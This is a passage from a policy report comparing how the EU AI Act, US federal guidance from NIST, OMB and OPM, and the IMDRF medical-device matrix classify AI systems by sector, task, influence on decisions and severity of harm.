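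Whether harm can be reversed also depends on the person harmed. Two claimants may each wait 20 weeks for the same £1,800. One lives on savings until the money arrives, and the other loses a flat. The sector, the task and the error are identical, and the office can reverse both decisions equally easily. An assessor could not tell from the sector or the task which claimant will suffer lasting harm, but could at least infer from the sector that some claimants have no savings.

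Reversibility can also change without any change in the agent, its task or its sector. Abdelwahab explains that after the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. The same request from the same agent would now leave two days to recover the volume. An assessor who had classified the agent before this change would need to reassess it.

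## The EU AI Act's list of uses and its exemption for minor tasks

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems first by use and then by task. The provider, meaning whoever develops a system or sells it under their own name, checks whether the system's intended use is on the Act's list. If it is, the provider can still avoid the main duties by showing that the system performs only a minor task within that use.

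The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, largely because the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards had been published by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and so are new copies of the same model. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

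The most detailed interpretation of the rules so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. Even final guidelines would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

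### Intended purpose

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This is hard to determine for general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Terms of service that rule out recruitment won't keep the system out of the high-risk category if its advertisements show recruiters using it. An employer that turns a drafting tool into a tool for ranking job applicants may take on the provider's duties.

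The system must also count as AI, which under the Act means that it infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. Robodebt's income averaging followed a fixed formula, so a similar scheme in Europe would probably fall outside the Act, even though assessing people's entitlement to benefits is a listed use.

### The product-safety route

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The system must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also be of a kind that requires a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an independent body. (Some product laws let manufacturers follow official standards instead, and the AI Act leaves them that choice.)

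The 2026 regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous. In a lift, for example, a program that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would qualify, but one that shortens waiting times normally would not.

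The second half of this definition is close to a direct test of severity, since it depends on what happens if the component fails. But the test applies only to products that Annex I covers, so the sector still determines whether a component is tested at all. The sector also determines which law contains the duties. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

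### The eight areas and their listed uses

To be high-risk under Article 6(2), a system must match one of the 25 specific uses listed in Annex III, counting critical infrastructure as a single use. The annex groups these uses into eight areas, but working in one of those areas does not by itself make a system high-risk.

| Area | Listed uses, shortened |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely, categorising them by sensitive traits, recognising emotions |
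| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education | Deciding admissions, evaluating learning, assessing the right level of education, detecting prohibited behaviour by students |
| Employment | Recruiting and selecting people, managing working relationships |
| Essential services | Assessing eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness, pricing of life and health insurance, emergency calls and triage |
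| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk of becoming a victim, lie detection, reliability of evidence, risk of offending, profiling in investigations |
| Migration and borders | Lie detection, risk assessment, examining applications, identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

Most entries name both a field and a task, and the task is usually to assess, sort or identify people. Generating text or images is not a listed task, although a system that writes messages to sway voters could fall under the last entry. Biometrics is more a technique than a field, since airports, shops and police forces can all use it. Health is not a listed area, so hospital systems are high-risk mainly as medical devices or through the entry on emergency services.

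The entries on credit and recruitment concern individuals, so they exclude some systems that do the same work on companies. Scoring a company's creditworthiness from its accounts could involve nearly the same calculations as scoring a person's, but the European Commission says that only the program that scores a person is high-risk.

Classification can also depend on who uses the system. Software that an accounting firm uses to look for money laundering, to meet its own legal obligations, does not count as law enforcement, but it could if the police delegated that work to the firm.

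The clearest example is on the European Commission's website for people applying the Act. An employment agency's system that ranks vacancies for jobseekers is high-risk, but a tool that jobseekers use to rank vacancies for themselves is not on the list. Both tools are used in employment and both rank vacancies, so neither a sector label nor a task label would distinguish them. The Commission treats them differently because the jobseeker controls the second tool, outside the recruitment process.

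The number of comparisons a biometric system makes does not alone determine how the Act classifies it. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo only verifies identity, so it is not high-risk. If the gate also checks the face against a criminal database, it becomes a remote identification system. A power plant scanner that compares each visitor with a database of authorised people also makes many comparisons, but it doesn't count as a remote identification system because its purpose is to let people in and they take an active part.

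### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system within a listed use if it meets any one of four conditions. This exemption does not apply to the product-safety route.

| Condition | Example that can qualify | Example that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Judging the applicants' suitability |
| (b) Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished assessment | Replacing it with a substantially different one |
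| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Proposing new grades based on the old ones |
| (d) A preparatory task | Finding the law and guidelines relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim |

The European Commission illustrates the first condition with systems that handle visa documents. A system can scan the documents, convert them to text, file them in fixed folders such as "identity documents" and mark exact duplicates, and still be exempt. It loses the exemption if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", hides any of them, ranks them in a way that evaluates them, or suggests next steps. Assigning scores or rankings is generally more than a narrow procedural task because it involves judging what matters to the decision.

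The second and third conditions both require a person to have finished the work. Under the second, the system may make a decision clearer or check it for errors, but may not change anyone's rights or economic position. The third gives the system a larger role by letting it point out that a decision differs from earlier ones. A person may then change the decision, but only after properly reviewing both the original evidence and the system's output.

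The fourth condition covers work done before the assessment begins, such as indexing and searching. A system can qualify if it gives an official general information, but not if it makes a specific recommendation, because the Commission regards such a recommendation as playing a decisive role.

The two hiring experiments suggest that AI recommendations often influence people's decisions, but not always. People mostly followed severely biased recommendations in one experiment but gave the AI's grades little weight in the other. A fixed rule against recommendations therefore covers some systems that users largely ignore. The alternative would be to measure each system's influence, which few providers could do before selling it.

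Human involvement alone does not exempt a system. How people work with the system matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. In the European Commission's recruitment examples, a tool that produces a "top 5" of candidates remains high-risk even though recruiters may override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision.

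The Act mostly sorts the four systems from the beginning by task. The recruitment ranker is high-risk, and so is the hospital's triage ranker, because emergency triage is a listed use. The Commission exempts software that sends personalised emails acknowledging job applications, so at least the routine work of the recruitment letter-drafter would qualify for the exemption. The hospital letter-drafter doesn't match any listed use, though it could still be high-risk if its aftercare advice made it a medical device. But the two rankers are classified alike because both their uses are on the list, and a shop's product recommender, which also ranks options, is not.

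### What the filter leaves out

The filter is based on the reasoning that a system does not pose a significant risk of harm if it does not materially influence a decision. "Materially influence" means affecting the substance of the decision and therefore its outcome. The filter mainly tests how much a system influences a decision. A provider whose system meets one of the conditions doesn't have to estimate how likely a failure is, how many people it would affect or whether anyone could undo it. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain.

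A system can harm people without assessing their cases. Detecting incomplete forms so that an office can return them to applicants could qualify as a narrow procedural task. Suppose a visa office receives 100,000 complete forms a year and the system wrongly flags 1% of them. If staff return every flagged form, 1,000 people have to apply again, and some will miss the start of a job or a university course. One system has then caused the same failure in all 1,000 cases, and the office may be unable to reverse the consequences.

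Most filing errors are probably less serious than errors in deciding cases, since someone still has to read the file. The exemption saves providers from full documentation and testing for every scanner and calendar tool in a listed area. It works reasonably well for identifying tools that influence decisions, but less well for identifying tools whose failures could delay a case or remove information before anyone considers it.

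### Profiling

A system within a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets a filter condition. EU law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about an individual, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Simply grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count, because it involves no prediction or judgement.

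In an example from the European Commission, an AI system profiles recruiters rather than job applicants. A company uses the system to check whether its recruiters are departing from earlier patterns of decisions, and the system evaluates their personal characteristics in the process. The system might otherwise be exempt under the third condition, but the profiling makes it high-risk. A similar audit that uses only anonymised data about past hiring can be exempt.

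The override largely repeats the filter's other limits for systems that rank people. A program that scores job applicants from their CVs does more than a narrow procedural task, and it normally profiles them as well. The override matters more for systems whose main task looks harmless, such as the recruiter audit.

By contrast, a customs system that scores a shipment's risk from its route, contents and payment method is not profiling anyone. The override therefore depends on whether the score is about a person.

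### Linked components and agents

A provider could try to avoid the rules by splitting one system into several minor ones. One component might extract qualifications from CVs, another might compare them with the job description, and a third might rank the results. The European Commission would judge the components together if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The component that extracts qualifications would then lose an exemption it might have had on its own.

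A component can stay exempt if it is separable and doesn't feed or structure the outputs that influence a decision. An interview calendar could meet this test even if the same company also sold a ranking tool, but a summariser whose text the ranking tool uses could not.

The same approach applies to agents. An agent that files CVs and books interviews might qualify for the exemption if a recruiter chooses whom to invite. If the agent also makes that choice, all the linked steps count as one high-risk system.

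The draft is less clear about agents that perform only minor tasks. One passage rules out the filter for any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Taken literally, this would exclude even the agent that only does filing and booking. The draft's fuller explanation rules out the filter only if the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, which is probably what the Commission means.

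### Documentation and registration

Providers decide whether the filter applies. If it does, neither the provider nor the organisation that uses the system has the main duties that apply to high-risk systems. The provider must still document its assessment before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the intended purpose, explain why the system falls within a listed use, identify the filter condition that applies and explain why the system does not profile people.

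The European Parliament and Council kept both duties in 2026 but deleted two items from the original Act's registration form: a short summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption and a list of the countries where the system was available. Providers must still state which filter condition applies. A buyer who checks the database can therefore see that a provider regards its tool as "preparatory" but can't see the provider's reasons.

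National authorities can ask for the full assessment. They can also re-examine a classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and impose a penalty if the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules. No one knows how well these checks will work, since the rules do not apply yet.

### How the Commission can change the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation if they fall within the eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already there. It must consider the criteria in Article 7(2) (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 7*), which include several task properties that play little or no part when a provider classifies a system.

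| Property | When the Commission amends the list | When a provider classifies a system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | Considers the nature and amount of data | No direct role |
| Aggregation | No explicit mention | Producing a score usually rules out the filter |
| Ranking or generating | No explicit mention | Ranking usually rules out the filter |
| Degree of influence | Considers autonomy and whether a person can override the system | Central to the filter |
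| Reversibility | Considers how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome | No direct role |

The Commission must also consider how many people a harm could affect, how intense it could be, how widely the system is used and whether it has already caused harm. Among other criteria, it must consider whether the people affected can opt out, how much less power they have than the organisation using the system, the system's benefits and the protection available under existing law. Article 7(2) assigns no weights to these criteria, so two careful assessors could agree on every one and still disagree on the result.

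These criteria cover exposure, likelihood and severity, the three parts of expected harm. The filter covers much less, so a provider whose system recommends benefit refusals cannot leave the high-risk category by showing that the system affects only 20 people a year and that officials can correct every mistake within a day. The Commission would have to consider both facts if it were deciding whether to add that use to the list.

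The reversibility criterion in Article 7(2) provides limited information about which uses to add. Under the article, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible, but the Commission can add a use only if it poses a risk of those same harms. The criterion will therefore give the same result for almost every serious candidate, and it can't easily separate a wrongful refusal that an official corrects the next day from one that makes somebody lose their home.

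The Commission's power to amend the list under Article 7 is also limited to the eight areas in Annex III. The Commission could not add a system outside those areas, even one that acted alone, affected millions of people and caused permanent harm.

### The 2026 review of Annex III

The European Commission must review the listed uses every year. It published its first findings in May 2026 in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, which the Council circulated as document ST 9543/26. The review drew on consultations with national governments, a public consultation and a study of incident reports.

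Many governments saw no need to change Annex III and thought it too early to judge rules that did not yet apply. Around 20% of the 547 responses to the public consultation suggested adding uses, widening existing ones or adding new areas. The Commission counted respondents who left the relevant question blank as satisfied with the list, so the other 80% is not a reliable measure of support.

For the incident study, the Commission started with all 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor recorded from January 2024 to May 2025. It set aside those that were hypothetical, outside the Act or likely to fall under other parts of the law, then looked more closely at about 30% of the incidents. A third of these fell within Annex III's areas. For that third, it checked whether a listed use already covered the incident and, if not, whether the risk was at least as great as that of the existing uses.

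Many of the incidents were already covered, such as the use of algorithms to flag people receiving housing benefits for fraud. Others did not seem serious enough. AI cameras that detect traffic offences relate to law enforcement, but the Commission decided against adding them, mainly because the penalties are less intrusive than those for crimes. That reason concerns the stakes rather than the task, since a camera that identifies a criminal suspect may work in much the same way.

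The largest group of incidents that did not clearly fit the list involved political disinformation, mostly deepfake videos and images. The Commission planned to clarify how far the existing entry on elections covers such incidents. It also decided to monitor several other uses, including companion and mental health chatbots, tenant screening and debt collection, but proposed no change to Annex III.

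The incident data gave the Commission limited support for either adding or rejecting uses. The monitor collects short summaries, mainly from news reports, and the Commission acknowledged that they were incomplete and often too brief to classify. It still cited the absence of incidents as one reason not to list AI for independent study. But a program that keeps giving a capable pupil easy exercises could do lasting harm that the news never reports.

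The review identified one gap, in the Act's list of banned practices rather than in Annex III. No ban covered AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Regulation 2026/1744 added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems designed to produce such material, as well as systems that can foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards. The ban is based on what a system generates and applies in every sector.

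### How consistently people can apply the rules

In 2023, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit organisation, assessed 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore be from 18% to 58%.

That study is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the final Act and the draft guidelines, whose examples would settle some of the doubtful cases. It also measured how often the classifiers were unsure, not how often different people reached the same answer, and a provider and a regulator could each be certain but disagree.

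The filter may be the hardest part to apply consistently because it depends on how much a system influences a decision. In the OECD's consultation, people agreed less often about a system's autonomy than about its risks to human rights. The European Commission makes a small slip of this kind in one of its own examples, which describes software that organises CVs as performing a "narrow procedural task" but cites the condition for preparatory tasks. The software is exempt either way, and the Commission accepts that both conditions can apply to the same system. But whether software organises information or evaluates it does affect whether it is exempt, and many products do both. A CV database that lets recruiters search for "Python" is only retrieving information, but if it puts the closest matches first, it has started to rank the applicants.

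## NIST's framework and the US federal test for high-impact AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes documents for describing AI systems, as guidance for any organisation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, wrote a separate test for deciding which of the government's own AI systems are risky enough to need extra safeguards.

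### Recording the context and the task

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists good practices under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It has no high-risk category or other tiers. NIST describes it as voluntary, "non-sector specific, and use-case agnostic", so a bank and a hospital can work through the same steps.

Map is the function closest to classification. An organisation uses it to write down what a system is for, how it works and whom it could affect. For the hospital's triage ranker, the main entries might look like this:

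| Step | What NIST asks for | What the hospital might write |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.1 | Purpose, setting, users, relevant laws and possible impacts | Emergency department; used by triage nurses; could shorten or lengthen waits for urgent patients |
| MAP 2.1 | The specific task and the method | Orders waiting patients by urgency, using a classifier that estimates each patient's risk |
| MAP 2.2 | The system's limits, and how people will use and oversee its output | Less reliable for small children; nurses can change the order |
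| MAP 5.1 | Likelihood and magnitude of each impact | Dangerous delay: rare, possibly fatal. Short extra wait: common, minor |

The recruitment ranker would have a similar entry at MAP 2.1 but very different ones at MAP 1.1 and 5.1. The framework therefore records sector and task separately, as the OECD's does. Under the framework, the hospital also records the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, so a rare fatal delay isn't averaged with hundreds of short waits.

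NIST provides no rule for turning these entries into a decision and leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk. Suppose two hospitals both estimate that the ranker will dangerously delay one patient in 20,000. One could switch it on because its overworked nurses do worse, the other could reject it, and both would have followed the framework. This flexibility suits a voluntary guide for every industry, but it means the framework contains no testable prediction about severity.

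NIST published version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023 and says it is revising it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions alone would not change how the framework separates context from task.

### Two NIST lists organised by task

NIST has also published a vocabulary for the task entry. *AI Use Taxonomy* (NIST AI 200-1; Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024) lists 16 activities that people carry out with AI, including content creation, content synthesis, prediction and recommendation. The terms describe what the person gets from the system, regardless of technique or field. In the table at the start of this report, both letter-drafting systems would come under content creation and both ranking systems under prediction or recommendation, which matches the table's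 rows.

The taxonomy is meant to help people compare and evaluate systems across fields. If a hospital finds a good way to test a recommender, a recruitment firm can look it up under the same heading. Theofanos and colleagues don't rate the activities by how much harm they could do, and a recommendation has the same label whether it concerns a film or a heart operation.

The other list is part of NIST's work on cybersecurity, where a control is a safeguard, such as restricting who can change a model's training data. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls that an organisation creates by adapting a standard baseline to a particular situation. The proposed overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

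These categories cut across sectors. NIST gives both résumé review and credit underwriting as examples of predictive AI, because an attacker could tamper with the data or the model in much the same way in both. Some systems will fit two categories. A language model that ranks résumés is a generative model used for prediction, so an employer might need controls from both overlays.

The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and they don't score severity either. Under NIST's wider security standards, an organisation considers severity before it applies an overlay, when it chooses a baseline according to how much damage a breach could do. A ranker can also misjudge people when nobody has tampered with it, and security controls would not correct that. In January 2026, NIST published an outline for five reports, with the first two drafts due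 by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June.

### The federal test

OMB's test does sort systems. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, creates a single category of high-impact AI. A system belongs in it if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Does the system's output serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action?
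- Does that decision or action have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on one of the listed interests?

The interests are civil rights, liberties and privacy; access to programmes such as education, housing, credit and employment; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure and public safety; and strategic assets, including sensitive information.

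The first question is about how much influence the system has, which is a property of the task. The second is about what is at stake, and several of the interests are close to sector labels. An agency therefore can't apply the test using only a task label or only a sector label. The answer to the second question is no for a system that fully controls the office thermostat, and the answer to the first is probably no for a search tool that helps an official find a benefits rule.

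The federal test doesn't grade severity above its threshold. A wrongly refused loan and a fatal misdiagnosis both count as significant effects, so the systems that make these errors get the same label. An agency also doesn't have to consider how many people one error could affect, or whether someone could undo it.

The phrase "a principal basis" suggests that a decision can have more than one. If an agency gives an AI score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision and an interview 60%, the score is plausibly a principal basis, but only the interview would qualify as "the principal basis". Some accounts of the policy, including Brookings' assessment of federal AI use, quote the phrase with "the", which makes the test sound narrower than it is. OMB gives no percentage, so officials still have to judge how much influence counts as "principal".

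OMB also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision. Most combine a field with a task:

| Type of entry | Examples |
|---|---|
| Field and task | Diagnosing patients or assessing their risk; forecasting crime; screening applicants for federal jobs; deciding eligibility for benefits |
| Mainly a task | Moving robots or vehicles that could seriously injure people; picking individuals out of a crowd by their biometrics; limiting the reach of protected speech |
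| Generating text | Translation that is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision |

A system that ranks patients for triage in a federal hospital would fall under patient risk assessment. The translation entry is unusual in treating generated text as a potential high-impact output. It does so because of how an official uses the text, so the same model translating a museum leaflet would not qualify.

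An agency can overturn the presumption, but an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition, and the agency must publish a summary. A use that isn't on the list can still be high-impact under the two questions.

M-25-21 covers only AI, and OMB excludes software that only follows rules written by humans. A US system like Robodebt would therefore fall outside the test, and probably outside the EU's AI Act too.

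### Required practices, pilots and waivers

Agencies must follow seven practices for every high-impact use. They must:

- test the system before deployment, under conditions that reflect its real use;
- complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and an accountable official signs;
- monitor performance and harmful effects;
- train the people who operate the system;
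- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- invite feedback from users and the public.

The required practices address reversibility through fail-safes and appeals, but reversibility plays no part in deciding which systems are high-impact. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

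Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are small and short, the chief AI officer has approved them, and people can opt out where possible. The exemption could cover many uses, because nearly 60% of federal uses with a known stage of development were pilots or had not reached deployment, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). But small pilots expose fewer people to a failure, and agencies must still apply the practices to them where practicable.

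The chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. For example, requiring a human to approve an automatic emergency shutdown could cause the accident the shutdown is meant to prevent. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days and recertify the waiver every year.

M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, issued guidance on applying it. The memo does not apply to national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the seven practices.

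### How the test works in hiring

OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) applies the test to individual tasks within one field, hiring, and shows how much the result can depend on the word "principal". This is OPM's interpretation, so each agency still makes its own decisions.

| What the AI does | Usually not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts job advertisements or scoring criteria | Officials review, revise and adopt the draft, and validate any criteria against the actual job | Nobody documents a substantive review or validation |
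| Checks applicants against minimum requirements | An official reviews the whole application and bases the decision on it | Officials in practice just approve the output |
| Scores or ranks applicants | An official does the same, and can trace each score to the criteria and the applicant's answers | Nobody can trace or review the score |
| Checks files before a final job offer | It flags only administrative problems, and staff verify any flag that could cost someone the job | Its output influences rankings, ratings or eligibility |

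OPM usually doesn't consider analysis of completed hiring high-impact either, because the results describe totals rather than individual applicants. An agency that later used those results to make a decision about an individual would have to assess that use separately.

Generating isn't always the safer task, as the entry on drafting criteria shows. If a language model drafts a scoring key that wrongly penalises career breaks, the failure is shared even if a human does all the scoring. OPM recognises this risk and relies on validation to catch the mistake before anyone uses the key.

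OPM is much more lenient towards ranking than the European Commission, whose draft guidelines keep tools that rank job applicants in the high-risk category. OPM instead considers where the justification for the decision comes from. The official must review the underlying record, not just sign the decision, and should be able to reach the same result from the original documents.

Taken literally, that last condition requires the AI to have no influence on the result. OPM relies on written reasons and an available record rather than asking agencies to measure that influence. Reasons written after seeing a recommendation are weak evidence that the reviewer decided independently. In the University of Washington experiment, participants had all the candidates' details and still reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly.

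The conditions are also hard to meet while keeping the time savings that make ranking attractive. An official who reads only the top of the list saves time, but the ranking then determines the outcome for everyone further down, so the use should count as high-impact under OPM's own reasoning.

In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM mainly argues that agencies were needlessly avoiding useful tools. It puts the average federal hiring time at 87 days and describes agencies as "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. An agency that treated every drafted job advertisement as high-impact would spend a lot of effort on text that a human would rewrite anyway.

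Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, called the guidance generally positive in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), but objected that a tool could assess, summarise and recommend candidates, greatly affecting who gets the job, and still avoid the required safeguards.

Whether a ranker is high-impact can depend on whether busy officials read the files, which may change from month to month. Monitoring might show that they have stopped, but an agency that has classified the ranker as not high-impact no longer has to do the monitoring OMB requires. OPM partly addresses this by calling for sampling and quality checks when AI screens applicants, and its model form commits the agency to revisit the decision if audits show that review isn't working.

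### The 2025 inventory

Civilian agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. The latest consolidated list, for 2025, has 3,611 uses, and agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that another 110 were on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but agencies decided they did not meet the definition. Counting them would raise the high-impact share from 12.3% to 15.4%.

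The share varies enormously between the three agencies with the most uses:

| Agency | Uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 58.6% |
| All reporting agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12.3% |

The agencies' different missions explain some of this. NASA told FedScoop that most of its systems were still in research, and Veterans Affairs runs a national hospital system. The contrast between Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services is harder to explain. Brookings counted 89 health and medical uses at Health and Human Services, so even if both of the department's high-impact uses were among them, only about 2% of those 89 would be high-impact. The department also removed the label from several systems it had previously considered significant for the public, according to FedScoop's *Fewer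 than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*.

Veterans Affairs gave the high-impact label to a tool that summarises clinical data, a call-centre voice bot and a system that detects unusual behaviour on its network. These examples suggest that the department reads the test broadly, but agency totals can't prove that two agencies would classify the same system differently. Proving that would require officials from both agencies to classify the same system descriptions.

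The closest available comparison is between the 2024 and 2025 lists, in which Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of the matched uses that had counted as affecting rights or safety under the Biden administration's rules, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Eight others gained one. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, agencies explained the change by saying that the output was not a principal basis for a decision.

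The Federation of American Scientists points out that the Biden-era definition of rights-impacting AI already used the phrase "principal basis". The presumption changed more, because it had covered listed uses that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, a lower bar than being a principal basis for it. Some of the 32 systems may have changed between the two years, but the new wording alone could have moved others out of the category without making them any safer.

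Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, and that it would be easier to ask whether the system is part of the decision process. Officials would probably agree more often on the second question, but it would also cover many minor tools, such as a program that scans application forms, so agencies would have to do less testing on each system.

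Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk measures. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had implemented every required practice, and agencies had first published their lists before the April deadline, so a blank entry doesn't prove that an agency skipped the work. But outsiders can't tell whether a safeguard is missing or just wasn't described.

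The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Small Business Administration (SBA) had not consistently disclosed its AI uses. In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

### Checking the labels against harm

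NIST provides terms for describing a task, and OMB provides a two-part legal test that combines influence with stakes. Neither has published evidence that systems with a particular label do more harm when they fail. The Brookings assessment examined classification and paperwork, not what happened to the people affected.

The inventory can't yet fill this gap because it doesn't measure exposure. One entry may be a laboratory experiment and another a chatbot for 10,000 employees. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify common commercial products together instead of listing each use. Totals also change with reporting habits. NASA's rose from 18 to 425 in a year, which the agency attributed mainly to fuller reporting. The size of the overall increase is also uncertain. Government Executive reports 105% and Brookings 69%, apparently because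 they started from different totals for 2024.

The 110 uses that agencies removed from the presumed list would be a good starting point for a test. Researchers could pair each one with a high-impact use in the same field, record how often both systems ran and failed, and have people who didn't know the labels rate the harm from each failure. If failures among the 110 proved just as harmful, "principal basis" would be a poor guide to severity, at least near the threshold. The comparison would have to account for the seven practices, since agency testing and a way to appeal might reduce the harm from a high-impact system.

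## Medical device, Canadian and Singaporean schemes that score the task

A medical device regulator has to decide which products need the most attention by looking at what each one does and how ill the patient is, because all of them are in the same sector, health. Canada's scheme for government decisions and Singapore's framework for AI agents cover many sectors, but they use some of the same task properties.

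### The medical device matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, published a matrix for software that has a medical purpose and isn't part of a hardware device. Under IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the manufacturer's description of the intended use places the software on two scales. One measures how much the software's information matters to a healthcare decision:

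- Software that treats or diagnoses leads to immediate or near-term action, such as delivering therapy or detecting a disease.
- Software that drives clinical management guides the next test or treatment. This level includes triage.
- Software that informs clinical management sets out options or brings information together, without triggering action soon.

The other scale rates the patient's situation. A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. In a serious situation, accuracy is important to avoid needless procedures or lasting harm, but there is usually time to think. A non-serious condition typically changes slowly and needs only minor treatment.

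| What the software does | Non-serious condition | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs care | I | I | II |
| Drives care | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Category IV has the highest impact. If each scale runs from 1 to 3, the whole matrix reduces to

category = significance + seriousness − 2, with a minimum of 1

The two scales therefore have equal weight, so software that treats a minor condition is in Category II, as is software that only informs doctors about a life-threatening one. The categories are relative, so Category IV is not necessarily twice as dangerous as Category II. IMDRF says that the matrix is not a regulatory classification and does not replace any country's rules.

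The hospital's triage ranker drives clinical management in critical situations, so it is in Category III. The same ranker in a clinic for minor chronic complaints would be in Category I. The hospital's letter-drafter has no medical purpose when it confirms appointments, so the matrix doesn't cover that use. If it compiled aftercare instructions for individual patients, it might count as informing clinical management, which would put it in Category I for serious conditions and Category II for critical ones.

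Aggregating information counts as informing, the lowest level of significance. This rating may be too low for summaries, because doctors can't easily notice what a summary leaves out. A program that only stores old blood pressure readings would get the same significance rating.

The scale for the patient's situation also combines how badly a mistake could hurt the patient with whether the user has time to notice it. Both can raise the average harm from a failure, but they call for different precautions. Reversibility affects the category only through the patient's condition, because the definitions include lasting harm. IMDRF names other influences on safety, such as the user's ability to detect a wrong output, but leaves them out of the category because they aren't evident from the intended use.

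Even IMDRF's worked examples can be hard to reconcile with its definitions. It places sound therapy for tinnitus in Category III, as treatment of a serious condition, but also describes the therapy as a minor intervention. IMDRF treats minor interventions as one sign of a non-serious condition, which would point to Category II.

A later document, IMDRF (2025), gives examples linking particular software features to risks. The original matrix is still used as a reference, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still displayed it on its website in 2026.

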